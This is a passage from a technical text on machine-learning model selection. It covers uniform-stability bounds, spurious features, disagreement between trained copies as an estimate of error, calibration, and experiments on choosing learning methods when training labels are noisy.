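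Bousquet and Elisseeff show that many regularised methods, which add a penalty for complexity to the training loss, meet this condition. Plain accuracy fits the definition less well. Each answer is either right or wrong, so removing an example either changes the loss on some input by 1 or never changes it. If the loss never changes, $\beta = 0$ and the method always returns the same function, as the constant predictor does. To avoid this problem, they use models that output a number, whose sign is the answer, and a loss that gives a partial penalty to outputs close to zero.

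The same theory explains why a developer shouldn't push the gap as low as it will go. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the complexity penalty. For a broad class of regularised linear models, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the expected loss on new data is at most

$$R(w^*) + \lambda \lVert w^* \rVert^2 + \frac{2\rho^2}{\lambda m}$$

where $w^*$ is any fixed model to compare against, $\lVert w^* \rVert$ is the size of its weights, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. The last term limits the expected gap, and a larger $\lambda$ always makes it smaller. But a larger $\lambda$ also makes the middle term grow, because the penalty stops the model from fitting real patterns. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the weights go to zero and the model becomes a constant predictor. The bound is lowest where the last two terms are equal, so the best setting by this measure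 leaves room for a gap.

Later work has made the stability guarantee much tighter. The 2002 bound multiplies the stability level by roughly $\sqrt{m}$. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, made the first large improvement, and in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) they replaced that factor with logarithms. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the dependence on sample size to a single factor of $\log m$, which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed. Up to a constant, the gap is now at most

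$$\gamma \ln(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest change in loss from replacing one example. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, then constructed a learning problem with a gap of this size, so nobody can get a better general rate from stability and a bounded loss alone.

These results limit the gap but not $R_{\text{emp}}$, so a stable method can still have a high error. They also assume that the new data comes from the same distribution as the training data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that the definition of stability does not favour any particular kind of model. For example, a method that learns "blue water means boat" from every possible sample of the photographs is as stable as one that learns the shape of a hull.

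### Two features that coincide in every split

A small example shows why no refinement of these measures can establish robustness from in-distribution performance. Suppose every boat photograph in a collection shows both a hull and blue water, and every other photograph shows neither. One model labels a photograph "boat" when it detects a hull, and another when it detects blue water. In photographs from a new source, the boats are all on land and all the other photographs show open water.

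| Photographs | Hull | Blue water | Correct answer | Hull model | Water model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four splits | Yes | Yes | Boat | Boat | Boat |
| All four splits | No | No | No boat | No boat | No boat |
| New source | Yes | No | Boat | Boat | No boat |
| New source | No | Yes | No boat | No boat | Boat |

Both models score 100% on training, validation, holdout and test data, so all their score gaps are zero, and they agree on every photograph in the collection. The hull model still scores 100% on the new source, while the water model scores 0%.

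The two models give identical answers to these photographs, so any statistic computed from those answers has the same value for both, including accuracy, every score gap and prediction disagreement. Looking inside the models would show that they use different features, but you still couldn't tell from the photographs which feature is right. A second world in which the label means "open water" and the hulls are the coincidence could produce exactly the same photographs and labels, and there the water model would be the robust one. A selection rule that uses only the splits must make the same choice in both worlds, so it has a regret of 100 points in one of them, and collecting more photographs from the same source doesn't change this.

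Real spurious features rarely match the label perfectly, so validation scores can help a developer identify the model that doesn't rely on one. When blue water matches the label in only 95% of photographs, as in the first version of the boat example, the hull model has a higher validation score than the water model, although both still have a gap of about zero. But the model with the higher score isn't always the better one. If 10% of the recorded labels are wrong and the hull model scores 90%, a model that uses a spurious feature matching 95% of the recorded labels will score higher.

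To say anything about the new source, a developer has to add an assumption or some data. One possible assumption limits the size of the shift. If no kind of labelled photograph is more than $k$ times as common in the new data as in the old source, then a model's error can grow by at most a factor of $k$:

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}} \le k \cdot \text{err}_{\text{old}}$$

With $k = 5$, a model with a true error of 1% on the old source has an error of at most 5% on the new one. This guarantee depends on the level of error, not on the score gap. The guarantee fails in the boat example because boats on land never occur in the old source, so no finite $k$ is large enough. An assumption can also come from knowledge of the subject. A developer who knows that boats can be on land has a reason to distrust the water model, even if nothing in the data suggests it.

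In this example, a single correctly labelled photograph of a boat on land would show the developer which model fails, though noisy labels would make more photographs necessary. Labelled photographs from several harbours and boatyards would also work if the link between boats and water varied among them, because only the water model's score would then vary from place to place. With unlabelled photographs from the new source, the developer would see the two models disagree on every one and could conclude that at least one model fails there, but would still need a label to find out which.

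## When disagreement between trained models measures error

Disagreement between two models sets a minimum for their error, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ, but the error can be much higher if they make the same mistakes. Yet researchers have found that for many kinds of model the rate of disagreement is close to the error rate. If developers could rely on this, they could measure error on new data without labelling any of it.

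### Early work with unlabelled data

Schuurmans (1997), in *A New Metric-Based Approach to Model Selection*, used unlabelled inputs to choose among curves of increasing complexity fitted to the same few data points. The distance between two curves can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth. If two curves each appear to be 1 unit from the truth on the training points but are 5 units apart on unlabelled inputs, at least one must be 2.5 units or more from the truth, so its training error understates its true error. The method picks the most complex curve that passes this check against all the simpler ones.

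In *Co-validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) studied classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of answers. They derived bounds on test error from how often two classifiers with independent training sets disagree.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, then found a much closer relationship than the bounds require. They trained pairs of models to zero training error on two independent samples of the same size and compared the models' answers on fresh inputs. For neural networks, decision trees and kernel support vector machines (an older type of classifier), disagreement nearly equalled test error, even as they changed the size of the training sets.

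Nakkiran and Bansal showed that disagreement is higher than error on many inputs and lower on many others, and that the differences nearly cancel. Real models therefore don't fit the simple explanation for why the two match on average, which is that every input is either so easy that all models get it right or so hard that they all guess at random. If that were true, disagreement would equal error on every input, because with ten possible answers, two guessing models disagree 90% of the time and each is wrong 90% of the time.

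### The equality and its proof

Jiang and colleagues found a condition under which the differences cancel exactly. They define the generalization disagreement equality as the case where two independently trained copies of a model disagree, on average, as often as one copy is wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Dis}(f,g)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{err}(f)]$$

The averages are over everything random in training, which can include the choice of training data. The condition is calibration, which here means that the share of copies giving an answer, treated as a probability, matches how often that answer is correct. If 80% of the copies answer "boat" on each of a thousand photographs, calibration requires about 800 of those photographs to show boats.

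The proof takes three steps. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of copies that give answer $k$ on input $x$.

1. Averaging the earlier formula for disagreement between copies over all inputs gives an expected disagreement of $1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k q_k(X)^2\big]$.
2. On an example with label $Y$, a random copy is right with probability $q_Y(X)$. The expected accuracy is therefore $\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y=k\}\big]$, where $\mathbf{1}\{Y=k\}$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise.
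3. Calibration says that among inputs with $q_k(X) = q$, a fraction $q$ have the label $k$. On average, then, $q_k(X)$ can replace the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Y=k\}$, and the expected accuracy becomes $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k q_k(X)^2\big]$.

Expected accuracy equals expected agreement, so expected error equals expected disagreement.

On photographs that 80% of the copies label "boat" and 20% don't, two random copies disagree 32% of the time, as before. If 80% of those photographs show boats, a random copy is wrong on 20% of the boats and 80% of the rest, so its error is also $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. But if only 60% of them show boats, the error is 44%, and if 95% do, it is 23%. The disagreement stays at 32% because it doesn't depend on the correct labels.

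The proof makes no assumption about the type of model or the source of the new data, so it also covers distribution shift. But the copies have to be calibrated on the new data, and being calibrated on data from the training source doesn't guarantee that they are.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that when calibration is imperfect, expected disagreement and expected error differ by at most the calibration error. They calculate this error by taking the mismatch between vote share and true frequency at each level of vote share, weighting it by how often that level occurs, and adding up the results.

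Calibration guarantees that average disagreement equals average error, but the two can also be equal without it. Suppose 10% of copies answer "boat" on each photograph in one half of the set and 20% do on each photograph in the other half. Two copies then disagree 18% of the time on the first half and 32% on the second, which averages 25%. If boats make up 25% of the first half and none of the second, the error is 30% on the first half and 20% on the second, which also averages 25%. The copies are badly calibrated on both halves, but error exceeds disagreement on the first half by as much as it falls short on the second.

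### Copies trained on different data and on the same data

Nakkiran and Bansal gave each model its own training set, which is difficult when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues asked whether two copies of a model trained on the same set would suffice if they differed only in their random starting values or in the order of the training examples. One would expect such copies to agree much more often than they are right, since they are trained on the same examples and the same wrong labels.

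The main tests used ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on three small-image datasets: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. When the copies were trained on different data, the test error was typically between 90% and 100% of the disagreement. When they were trained on the same data, it was typically between 100% and 130%. Sharing the data therefore makes disagreement lower than the error, but by less than one would expect.

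The size of the shortfall depends on the task. The table shows averages over 100 networks, each with 10,000 training examples.

| Dataset | What differs between copies | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting values | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-100 | Training data | 68.2% | 69.8% | 0.135 |
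| CIFAR-100 | Starting values | 68.1% | 59.5% | 0.382 |

On CIFAR-100, a developer who estimated error from the disagreement between copies trained on the same data would have underestimated it by almost 9 points. Calibration was worst in this case, as the theory predicts. But the calibration error of 0.382 only limits the difference between disagreement and error to 38 points, which is far too loose a bound to give a useful estimate.

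The proof concerns averages over many copies, but a developer would like to train only two. In a test on CIFAR-10, the disagreement of a single pair differed from the test error by 11% of the average of the two values, and averaging four pairs cut this to 3.4%. For a model with 20% error, those gaps are roughly 2 and 0.7 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues don't fully explain why single pairs come so close.

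When developers use disagreement to choose a model, ranking the candidates correctly matters more than estimating each one's error accurately. Jiang and colleagues varied settings such as width and learning rate on CIFAR-10 and measured how well disagreement ranked the resulting networks by error. With copies that differed only in the order of their training examples, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.81, meaning about 90% of pairs of settings were in the right order. Part of this success came from easily separating networks trained with data augmentation (randomly altered versions of the images) from those trained without it. Within each group, the correlation fell to about 0.6, or 80% of pairs in the right order. That is still much better than guessing, but less impressive for a developer whose candidates are all similar.

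### Mixed results on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues also measured disagreement under distribution shift, using PACS, which has images of the same seven classes in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). They trained networks on one style and tested them on all four. The networks in the table had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Copies were trained on the same PACS images.

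| Training style | Test style | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Art | Photographs | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Photographs | Art | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

Jiang and colleagues report that the equality approximately holds except in three cases, the last three rows containing sketches or cartoons. It is remarkable that it holds at all for a network trained on cartoons and tested on paintings. But the exceptions are very large, and disagreement did not reveal them. Art was by far the easiest of the three new styles for the networks trained on photographs, yet they disagreed most on art and least on cartoons.

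In the full results for these networks, disagreement was lower than error in 11 of the 12 tests on a new style, although it was slightly higher than error in all four tests on the training style. A developer who used disagreement to decide whether a network was safe to use on a new style would usually have been too optimistic.

### Checking calibration requires labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theory is circular in practice. The equality is guaranteed on a new dataset only if the copies are calibrated there, and checking this requires labels from that dataset. A developer who has those labels can measure the error directly, which is easier than measuring calibration because calibration requires estimating how often the label matches at each level of vote share. With 200 random labels and a true error of 30%,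 the direct estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the final version of their paper, after reading a draft of the objection.

A developer could avoid this circularity by assuming that calibration carries over from old data to new. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They ranked the images by how much the networks disagreed, then measured calibration as they included images with more disagreement. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both datasets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They saw the same pattern with ImageNet and PACS. So the guarantee is weakest on inputs that are difficult for the models, which is where a developer needs it most.

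The PACS experiments by Jiang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their networks trained on photographs had a calibration error of 0.05 on other photographs and 1.07 on cartoons. Kirsch and Gal show that this error can never exceed 2.

A shorter proof suggests a different interpretation of the equality between disagreement and error. Disagreement between copies is the error one would expect if the labels were drawn at random from the copies' own vote shares. Calibration means, in effect, that the real labels behave like such draws. The same result therefore holds for a single model that outputs probabilities. On this reading, disagreement measures how confident the models are as a group, so it can be low when the models are confidently wrong.

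However, Kirsch and Gal found that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration deteriorated, which the theory doesn't explain. Their objection is therefore stronger against the guarantee than against the observed relationship, which may have another cause.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, supports this distinction. It examined calibration on two shifted datasets: ImageNet-R, which contains art, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches. Calibration was much worse on both than on ordinary ImageNet, and worst on RxRx1. Yet a method based on agreement ranked the models almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, where 1 means the same order.

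Disagreement can rank models correctly even when the copies are badly calibrated. If every model's disagreement were half its error, for example, the ranking would be perfect. But the evidence for good rankings without calibration is limited to two datasets, and the method used, agreement-on-the-line, relies on agreement among many models on both old and new data instead of taking one pair's disagreement as its error. The same method ranked models in roughly the wrong order on some other datasets, with a correlation of −0.637 on tissue images from different hospitals. A developer therefore can't assume that disagreement will rank models well when the copies are badly calibrated.

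### Excess risk and total error

The equality between disagreement and error can also fail when there is random noise in the labels. Part of a model's error may then be unavoidable for any model, and the rest is its excess risk. Nikolaou shows that disagreement between copies trained on independent samples tracks the excess risk, and equals the total error only for methods that reproduce the noise in their predictions.

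The demonstration uses the artificial task whose lowest possible error is 15%. The correct answer depends on one feature with eight values, and the other 16 features are irrelevant. Nikolaou flipped the label 20% of the time for half of the values and 10% of the time for the others. Each method used 4,096 training examples. Because of rounding, excess risk can differ from test error minus 15% by a tenth of a percentage point.

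| Method | Test error | Excess risk | Disagreement, different samples | Disagreement, same sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 27.3% | 12.4% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Full decision tree | 28.0% | 13.0% | 30.6% | 10.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 21.3% | 6.3% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Random forest | 15.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The nearest-neighbour method answers with the label of the most similar training example. This is in effect a fresh noisy label, so comparing two copies is like comparing one copy with the noisy test labels. Where the flip rate is 20%, two copies disagree $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of the time, and each is wrong 32% of the time. Where it is 10%, both figures are 18%. With unlimited data, overall disagreement and error would both be 25%. With 4,096 examples, disagreement is 29.5% and error is 27.3%.

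The averaging in a random forest largely cancels the effect of individual wrong labels, so copies trained on different samples nearly always give the same answer, which is nearly always the best one available. The copies disagree on only 1.4% of inputs, but their error is 15.4% because the labels used to score them are still noisy. A developer who used the disagreement to estimate the error would underestimate it by 14 percentage points.

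The forests' vote shares are also badly calibrated. The copies are almost unanimous, but their answer matches the label only about 85% of the time. The nearest-neighbour copies are much better calibrated but make far worse predictions. So a method that satisfies the equality isn't necessarily better than one that violates it, and in this comparison the violation indicates better predictions.

How much the 14 points matter depends on the source of the noise. If the flipped labels are clerical mistakes, the forest is actually wrong on only about 1% of inputs, and its low disagreement reflects its accuracy better than its test error does. If the outcome itself is random, as a patient's recovery might be, the forest will be wrong 15% of the time in use, no matter how closely its copies agree.

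The last column shows that the kind of randomness also matters. Training a nearest-neighbour model involves no random choices, so two copies trained on the same sample are identical. Their disagreement is 0%, but their error is 27.3%. Disagreement between copies trained on the same data estimated error fairly well for the neural networks of Jiang and colleagues, but it doesn't do so for every method.

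### Modal bias

Disagreement tracks excess risk only if the answer that most copies give is usually the best one. Nikolaou calls that most common answer the modal prediction, and the error that remains in it is modal bias. In a task with two answers, let $\pi(x)$ be the share of copies that depart from the modal prediction on input $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the difference between the probabilities of the more likely and the less likely label. The excess risk is then the average over all inputs of

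$$
\begin{cases}
m(x)\,\pi(x) & \text{if the modal prediction is the best answer} \\
m(x)\,(1-\pi(x)) & \text{if it is not}
\end{cases}
$$

Two random copies disagree on an input $x$ with probability $2\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))$, whether the majority prediction is right or wrong. If 10% of copies differ from the majority prediction, two random copies disagree 18% of the time. With noise-free labels, a random copy then has a 10% chance of being wrong if the majority is right, and a 90% chance if the majority is wrong.

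When there is no modal bias, and $m(x)$ is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, Nikolaou proves that disagreement limits excess risk on both sides:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\text{Dis} \;\le\; \text{excess risk} \;\le\; \text{Dis}$$

In the artificial task, $\gamma$ is 0.6, because the noisiest labels are right 80% of the time and wrong 20%. The random forest's disagreement of 1.4% then puts its excess risk between 0.4% and 1.4%, and the actual figure is 0.5%. For nearest neighbour, the range is 8.9% to 29.5% and the actual figure 12.4%. The ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so they still show which method is better.

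This result and the equality hold under different conditions, which can conflict. Suppose the labels contain no noise and 80% of the copies answer "boat" on each photograph in a group. Calibration requires 20% of those photographs to show no boat, so the majority is wrong on one in five. If the majority were right on all of them, the error would be 20% and the disagreement 32%. With clean labels, then, copies that disagree can be perfectly calibrated only if they have some modal bias.

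On Nikolaou's task, modal bias accounted for only about 4% of the flexible methods' excess risk on average, across 72 combinations of method, sample size and noise level in which the models fitted their noisy training labels. It is a much bigger problem for models too simple for their task. A model that can only draw a straight line between two classes will draw nearly the same line from every sample, even if the true boundary is a curve. The detector that always answers "no boat" is again the extreme case, since it shows no disagreement and all of its excess risk comes from modal bias.

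Labelling mistakes that mostly go in one direction can cause modal bias in flexible models too. Suppose annotators miss 30% of boats but never report a boat that isn't there. A blurry photograph with a 60% chance of showing a boat then has only a 42% chance of getting the label "boat". Every copy of a model that learns the labels well will answer "no boat" for such photographs, even though "boat" is more likely to be correct.

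Combining copies by majority vote lowers disagreement but doesn't remove modal bias. If each copy departs from the modal prediction 20% of the time, the majority of three copies departs from it only 10.4% of the time. This lowers the error from 20% to 10.4% where the modal prediction is right, but raises it from 80% to 89.6% where the modal prediction is wrong. In both cases, the majority votes of different groups disagree with each other less than single copies do.

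The failures on PACS fit this account. The networks trained on photographs disagreed with each other on 21% of cartoons but were wrong on 67%. A network that is wrong where the most common answer is right must disagree with that answer. On average, networks disagree with the most common answer no more often than two random networks disagree with each other, so such errors account for at most 21 of the 67 percentage points. The most common answer must therefore have been wrong on at least 46% of the cartoons.

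Nikolaou suggests estimating modal bias without labels by comparing each method's modal prediction with the most common one across many different methods. The estimate is off by at most the error rate of this consensus. It works when only a few methods in a varied pool are biased, but it misses a bias that nearly all of them share, such as if every method had learned from the same photographs that blue water means a boat.

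## Selection experiments with noisy labels

If disagreement between the predictions of a learning method's copies tracks the method's excess risk, a developer could choose the method whose copies disagree least. In November 2026, Nikolaou ran the most direct test of this rule, using data with deliberately corrupted labels. The rule did well when all the candidate methods memorised their training labels, but badly when the candidates were more varied.

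### The two-halves rule

The rule chooses between learning methods with particular settings, such as a decision tree of a given depth, and not between individual trained models. It has four steps:

1. Split the labelled training data at random into two halves that share no examples.
2. Train one copy of each candidate method on each half.
3. Run both copies on a set of unlabelled inputs and count how often their answers differ.
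4. Choose the method whose copies differ least, and train it again on all the data.

Nikolaou measures variation by the entropy of the copies' answers. With only two copies, every input on which they differ adds the same amount to the entropy, so ranking methods by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by disagreement rate.

An invented example shows why choosing the method with the lowest disagreement might work better than validation when labels are noisy. Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, and two methods have true errors of 5% and 10%. Measured against the noisy labels, their errors are 23% and 26%, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 3. Suppose also that each copy of a method makes its mistakes independently and at random. Two copies of the better method then disagree on 9.5% of inputs and two copies of the worse one on 18%, a difference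 of 8.5 points. Counting disagreements also requires no labels, so the developer can use every unlabelled input available. This advantage depends on the copies' mistakes being independent, because mistakes that both copies make don't add to the count.

### Six methods that memorise their labels

The main experiment used 15 small public datasets, with at most 2,000 examples from each. Nikolaou set aside 30% of each dataset as a test set with its original labels, and corrupted the labels of the rest in one of three ways:

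- Symmetric noise replaced 20% of the labels with a different class chosen at random.
- One-way noise, in two-class tasks, flipped 40% of the labels of one class and 5% of the other. In tasks with more classes, it moved 35% of the labels to the next class in order.
- Boundary noise flipped labels more often where the classes are hard to tell apart, for an average of 16%.

Five random repetitions of each combination gave 225 cases. The six candidates were nearest neighbour, a full-depth decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting, a support vector machine and a neural network. Their settings were meant to let them reproduce their training labels, including the wrong ones.

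The rules compared with the disagreement rule scored the candidates on noisy labels. Holdout trained each candidate on 80% of the training data and scored it on the other 20%. Two-fold cross-validation trained the same two copies as the disagreement rule, but scored each on the half it wasn't trained on. Five-fold cross-validation trained five copies, each on four-fifths of the data, and scored each on the remaining fifth. The table gives the average regret in percentage points, measured on the clean test labels after retraining the chosen method on all the training data. It also gives computing time relative to holdout.

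| Rule | Symmetric | One-way | Boundary | All cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 0.83 | 2.18 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 2-fold cross-validation | 0.68 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 4.99 |
| Disagreement, two halves | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Disagreement, five folds | 0.25 | 2.29 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 5.05 |

A random choice would have a regret of 8.5 points, so every rule did much better than chance. The two-halves rule beat holdout by 0.81 points (95% interval 0.39 to 1.22) and two-fold cross-validation by 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.67). It performed about as well as five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. The difference was 0.01 points, with an interval from 0.21 points worse to 0.19 points better. These intervals account for the similarity between repetitions but not between the three noisy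 versions of each dataset, so they are probably a little too narrow.

The comparison with two-fold cross-validation is the most informative because both rules used the same trained copies. Disagreement between the copies was a better guide to the best method than each copy's accuracy on the other half's noisy labels.

Splitting the data in half only once gives a coarse estimate. When Nikolaou averaged the disagreement over three random splits, the regret fell to 0.31 points. This was 0.26 points lower (0.04 to 0.58) than with five-fold cross-validation and took two-thirds of the compute.

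The rule did better still in a separate experiment on five datasets, where each method had 12 training samples with freshly drawn label noise. Under symmetric noise, its regret among the methods that memorised their labels was 0.10 points, compared with 0.31 for holdout with the full validation set and 0.94 for holdout with only 40 validation examples. But only its advantage over holdout with 40 examples was distinguishable from chance, and developers rarely have 12 independently labelled samples.

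In both experiments, the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples and differed only in having clean labels. The experiments therefore measured accuracy on more data of the same kind, not robustness. The rule counted disagreements on the test inputs without using their labels. Nikolaou suggests that a developer expecting a shift could count disagreements on unlabelled inputs from the new source, but does not test this.

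### Why overlapping folds spoil the measure

Developers who already run five-fold cross-validation can compare those five models without training new copies, but any two of them share three-quarters of their training data, including the wrong labels in it. Models that have memorised the same wrong label agree on it, so the comparison misses the instability it is meant to detect.

Nearest neighbour shows this most clearly. Suppose the training photograph closest to a new one shows an empty pier but is wrongly labelled "boat". Four of the five models have the pier photograph in their training data, so they predict "boat". Only the fifth uses the next closest photograph, so at most one model in five can disagree with the majority, however noisy the labels are.

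If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, two nearest-neighbour copies with separate training data disagree 32% of the time, as calculated earlier. With the five overlapping models, the fifth model's answer also differs from the others' 32% of the time, but when it does, only four of the ten pairs of models disagree. The average disagreement between pairs is therefore 12.8%, which excludes most of the noise that nearest neighbour passes on to its answers.

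In the experiment, the five-fold version had nearly twice the regret of the two-halves version (1.01 points against 0.55), despite using more models. This supports the argument only weakly, because the interval for the difference just includes zero and most of the difference came from cases with one-way noise. The argument applies equally well to symmetric noise, but the two versions had almost equal regret there.

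### Rigid methods

The six candidates favoured the two-halves rule because none was too simple for its task. Nikolaou repeated the comparison with 19 candidates, adding methods such as shallow trees, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers using up to 27 neighbours. The rule's regret rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation and 9.9 for a random choice.

The rule failed because it favoured rigid methods, whose predictions depend little on the training sample. Models trained with such a method on different splits agree even where they are all wrong. The constant predictor is again the extreme case.

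Dropping the rigid methods first, by keeping only candidates that fit their training data almost perfectly, cut the regret only to 4.6 points, still worse than plain holdout at 3.3. With noisy labels, the best of the 19 candidates was usually a moderately regularised method that didn't reproduce the wrong labels, most often a support vector machine with a stronger penalty than the support vector machine in the original six. Requiring a near-perfect training score removed the best candidate in 85% of cases. This also counts against the idea, from the study by Farias and colleagues, that a high training score is a reason to prefer a model.

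In the experiment with 12 samples per method, choosing the least variable memorising method gave a regret of about 0.2 points relative to the best memorising method, but 6.5 points relative to the best of all 19 methods. The rule chose well among the memorising methods, but that group excluded better methods.

Results for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, show that memorising methods can be biased too. In 110 cases with noise added to the training targets, Nikolaou chose the method whose two copies gave the most similar numbers. This rule worked reasonably well among seven standard memorising methods. When five more were added, it picked the same nearest-neighbour method in 107 of the 110 cases. That method returns the recorded value for any training input but averages 25 neighbours for a new one, which made its predictions very steady but biased. The rule's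 mean regret was 0.095, in units of the target's variance, against 0.008 to 0.020 for holdout and cross-validation.

### Criteria based on the generalization gap

Nikolaou also tested criteria that are closer to the score gap. They use conditional mutual information, a quantity from learning theory that limits how far a method's error on new data can exceed its training error. To estimate it, a developer:

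1. pairs each example in one half of the data with an example in the other half;
2. trains one copy of the method on each half;
3. checks, for each pair, whether the two copies make the same mistakes on its two examples.

If they usually do, it made little difference which examples a copy trained on, so the gap must be small. Unlike the disagreement rule, this requires labels for the examples each copy didn't train on.

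A method that memorises its labels is right on the examples it trained on, so the count depends only on how often it is wrong on the others. For such methods the criterion should behave much like two-fold cross-validation, and it did. But a constant predictor makes the same mistakes whichever half it trains on, so it gets a perfect score of zero. The table shows the effect of this as regret relative to the best method in the same pool.

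| Rule | Regret, six candidates | Regret, all 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.50 | 9.86 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.80 | 8.91 |
| Disagreement, two halves | 0.55 | 7.48 |
| Training error plus a bound on the gap | 0.96 | 4.52 |
| 2-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 2.13 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.56 | 1.96 |

In the mixed pool, choosing by conditional mutual information was barely better than choosing at random. Adding the training error halved the regret, because test error is training error plus the gap between the two. The regret was still more than twice that of two-fold cross-validation on the same copies. The bound on the gap is too loose to rank methods well. For methods that memorise, a related bound was typically about 0.8, and the largest possible error is 1.

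This isn't an exact test of the hypothesis by Farias and colleagues, because conditional mutual information isn't the same as the gap between two scores. But conditional mutual information fails for the same reason that a criterion based only on the gap would, because rigid methods have small gaps however large their error is.

### Labels that are wrong mostly in one direction

One-way noise was hard for every rule, and it was the only type of noise where the two-halves rule did worse than five-fold cross-validation at choosing among the six candidates. Like the missed boats in the earlier example, it gives every copy the same bias. At the experiment's rates, annotators would mark 40% of photographs without a boat as "boat", and 5% of boats as "no boat". A photograph with a true probability $p$ of showing a boat then gets the label "boat" with probability $0.4\,(1-p) + 0.95\,p$, which exceeds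 one half when $p$ is above about 18%. The copies all learn to answer "boat" too readily, so disagreement between them doesn't reveal the error. Validation labels with the same noise don't reveal it either, because the same wrong answers count as correct.

*crowd-hpo* (2025), a study of tuning with labels from crowdworkers, reviews earlier findings that even a little noise in the validation signal can lead to much worse choices of settings, and that systematic errors confined to one part of the data can mislead standard validation.

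If the developer knows how often each class is mislabelled, they can work out from a model's score on the noisy labels what its score on the correct ones would be. Nikolaou estimated these rates without clean labels, by comparing the recorded labels with the most common answer among all the candidate models. With all 19 candidates, corrected five-fold cross-validation had the lowest regret of any rule, 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 without the correction. Nearly all the gain came from cases with one-way noise, where regret fell from 4.0 points to 2.8. Under symmetric noise, the correction can't change the ranking when the mislabelling rates are known exactly, because it multiplies all the differences between models' scores by the same factor.

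### Adding a consensus

The consensus criterion is Nikolaou's remedy for rigid methods. It adds the label-free estimate of modal bias described earlier. Let $\pi$ be the average share of a method's copies that depart from its modal prediction, and $D$ the share of inputs on which that prediction differs from the most common one across all methods. For a task with two classes, the score is

$$D(1-\pi) + (1-D)\,\pi$$

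and the developer picks the method with the lowest. If the consensus were always right, and the departures were spread evenly over the inputs, this would be the method's error rate. A constant predictor on a balanced task has $\pi = 0$ but $D = 50\%$, so it scores 50%. A flexible method with $\pi = 10\%$ and $D = 2\%$ scores 11.6%, and wins easily.

This reduced the regret with all 19 candidates from 7.5 points to 2.2, which was better than holdout and about the same as two-fold cross-validation, but worse than five-fold. The criterion uses no labels beyond those needed for training, so matching two-fold cross-validation is a good result. Still, Nikolaou recommends noise-corrected cross-validation for mixed pools, with disagreement as an extra check that adds little work.

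Among the six memorising methods, the criterion had a regret of 0.33 points, about the same as disagreement averaged over three splits and 0.23 (0.06 to 0.47) lower than five-fold cross-validation. But the consensus came from all 19 methods, including better ones that were excluded from the selection. A developer who had already trained all 19 would have little reason to consider only six.

The criterion also depends on the candidates making different mistakes. In a synthetic test, Nikolaou filled part of the pool with linear models that all missed the same curved boundary. The regret was 0.3 points when these models made up a quarter of the pool or less, but rose to 4.9 when they made up half, because the consensus had begun to include their mistakes. Giving each group of near-identical methods a single vote reduced it to 0.9. Grouping doesn't help when the noise flips labels in only one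 direction, because this biases all the methods the same way. Flipping up to 40% of one class's labels raised the regret from 0.3 points to 7.0.

### Stability as a small penalty

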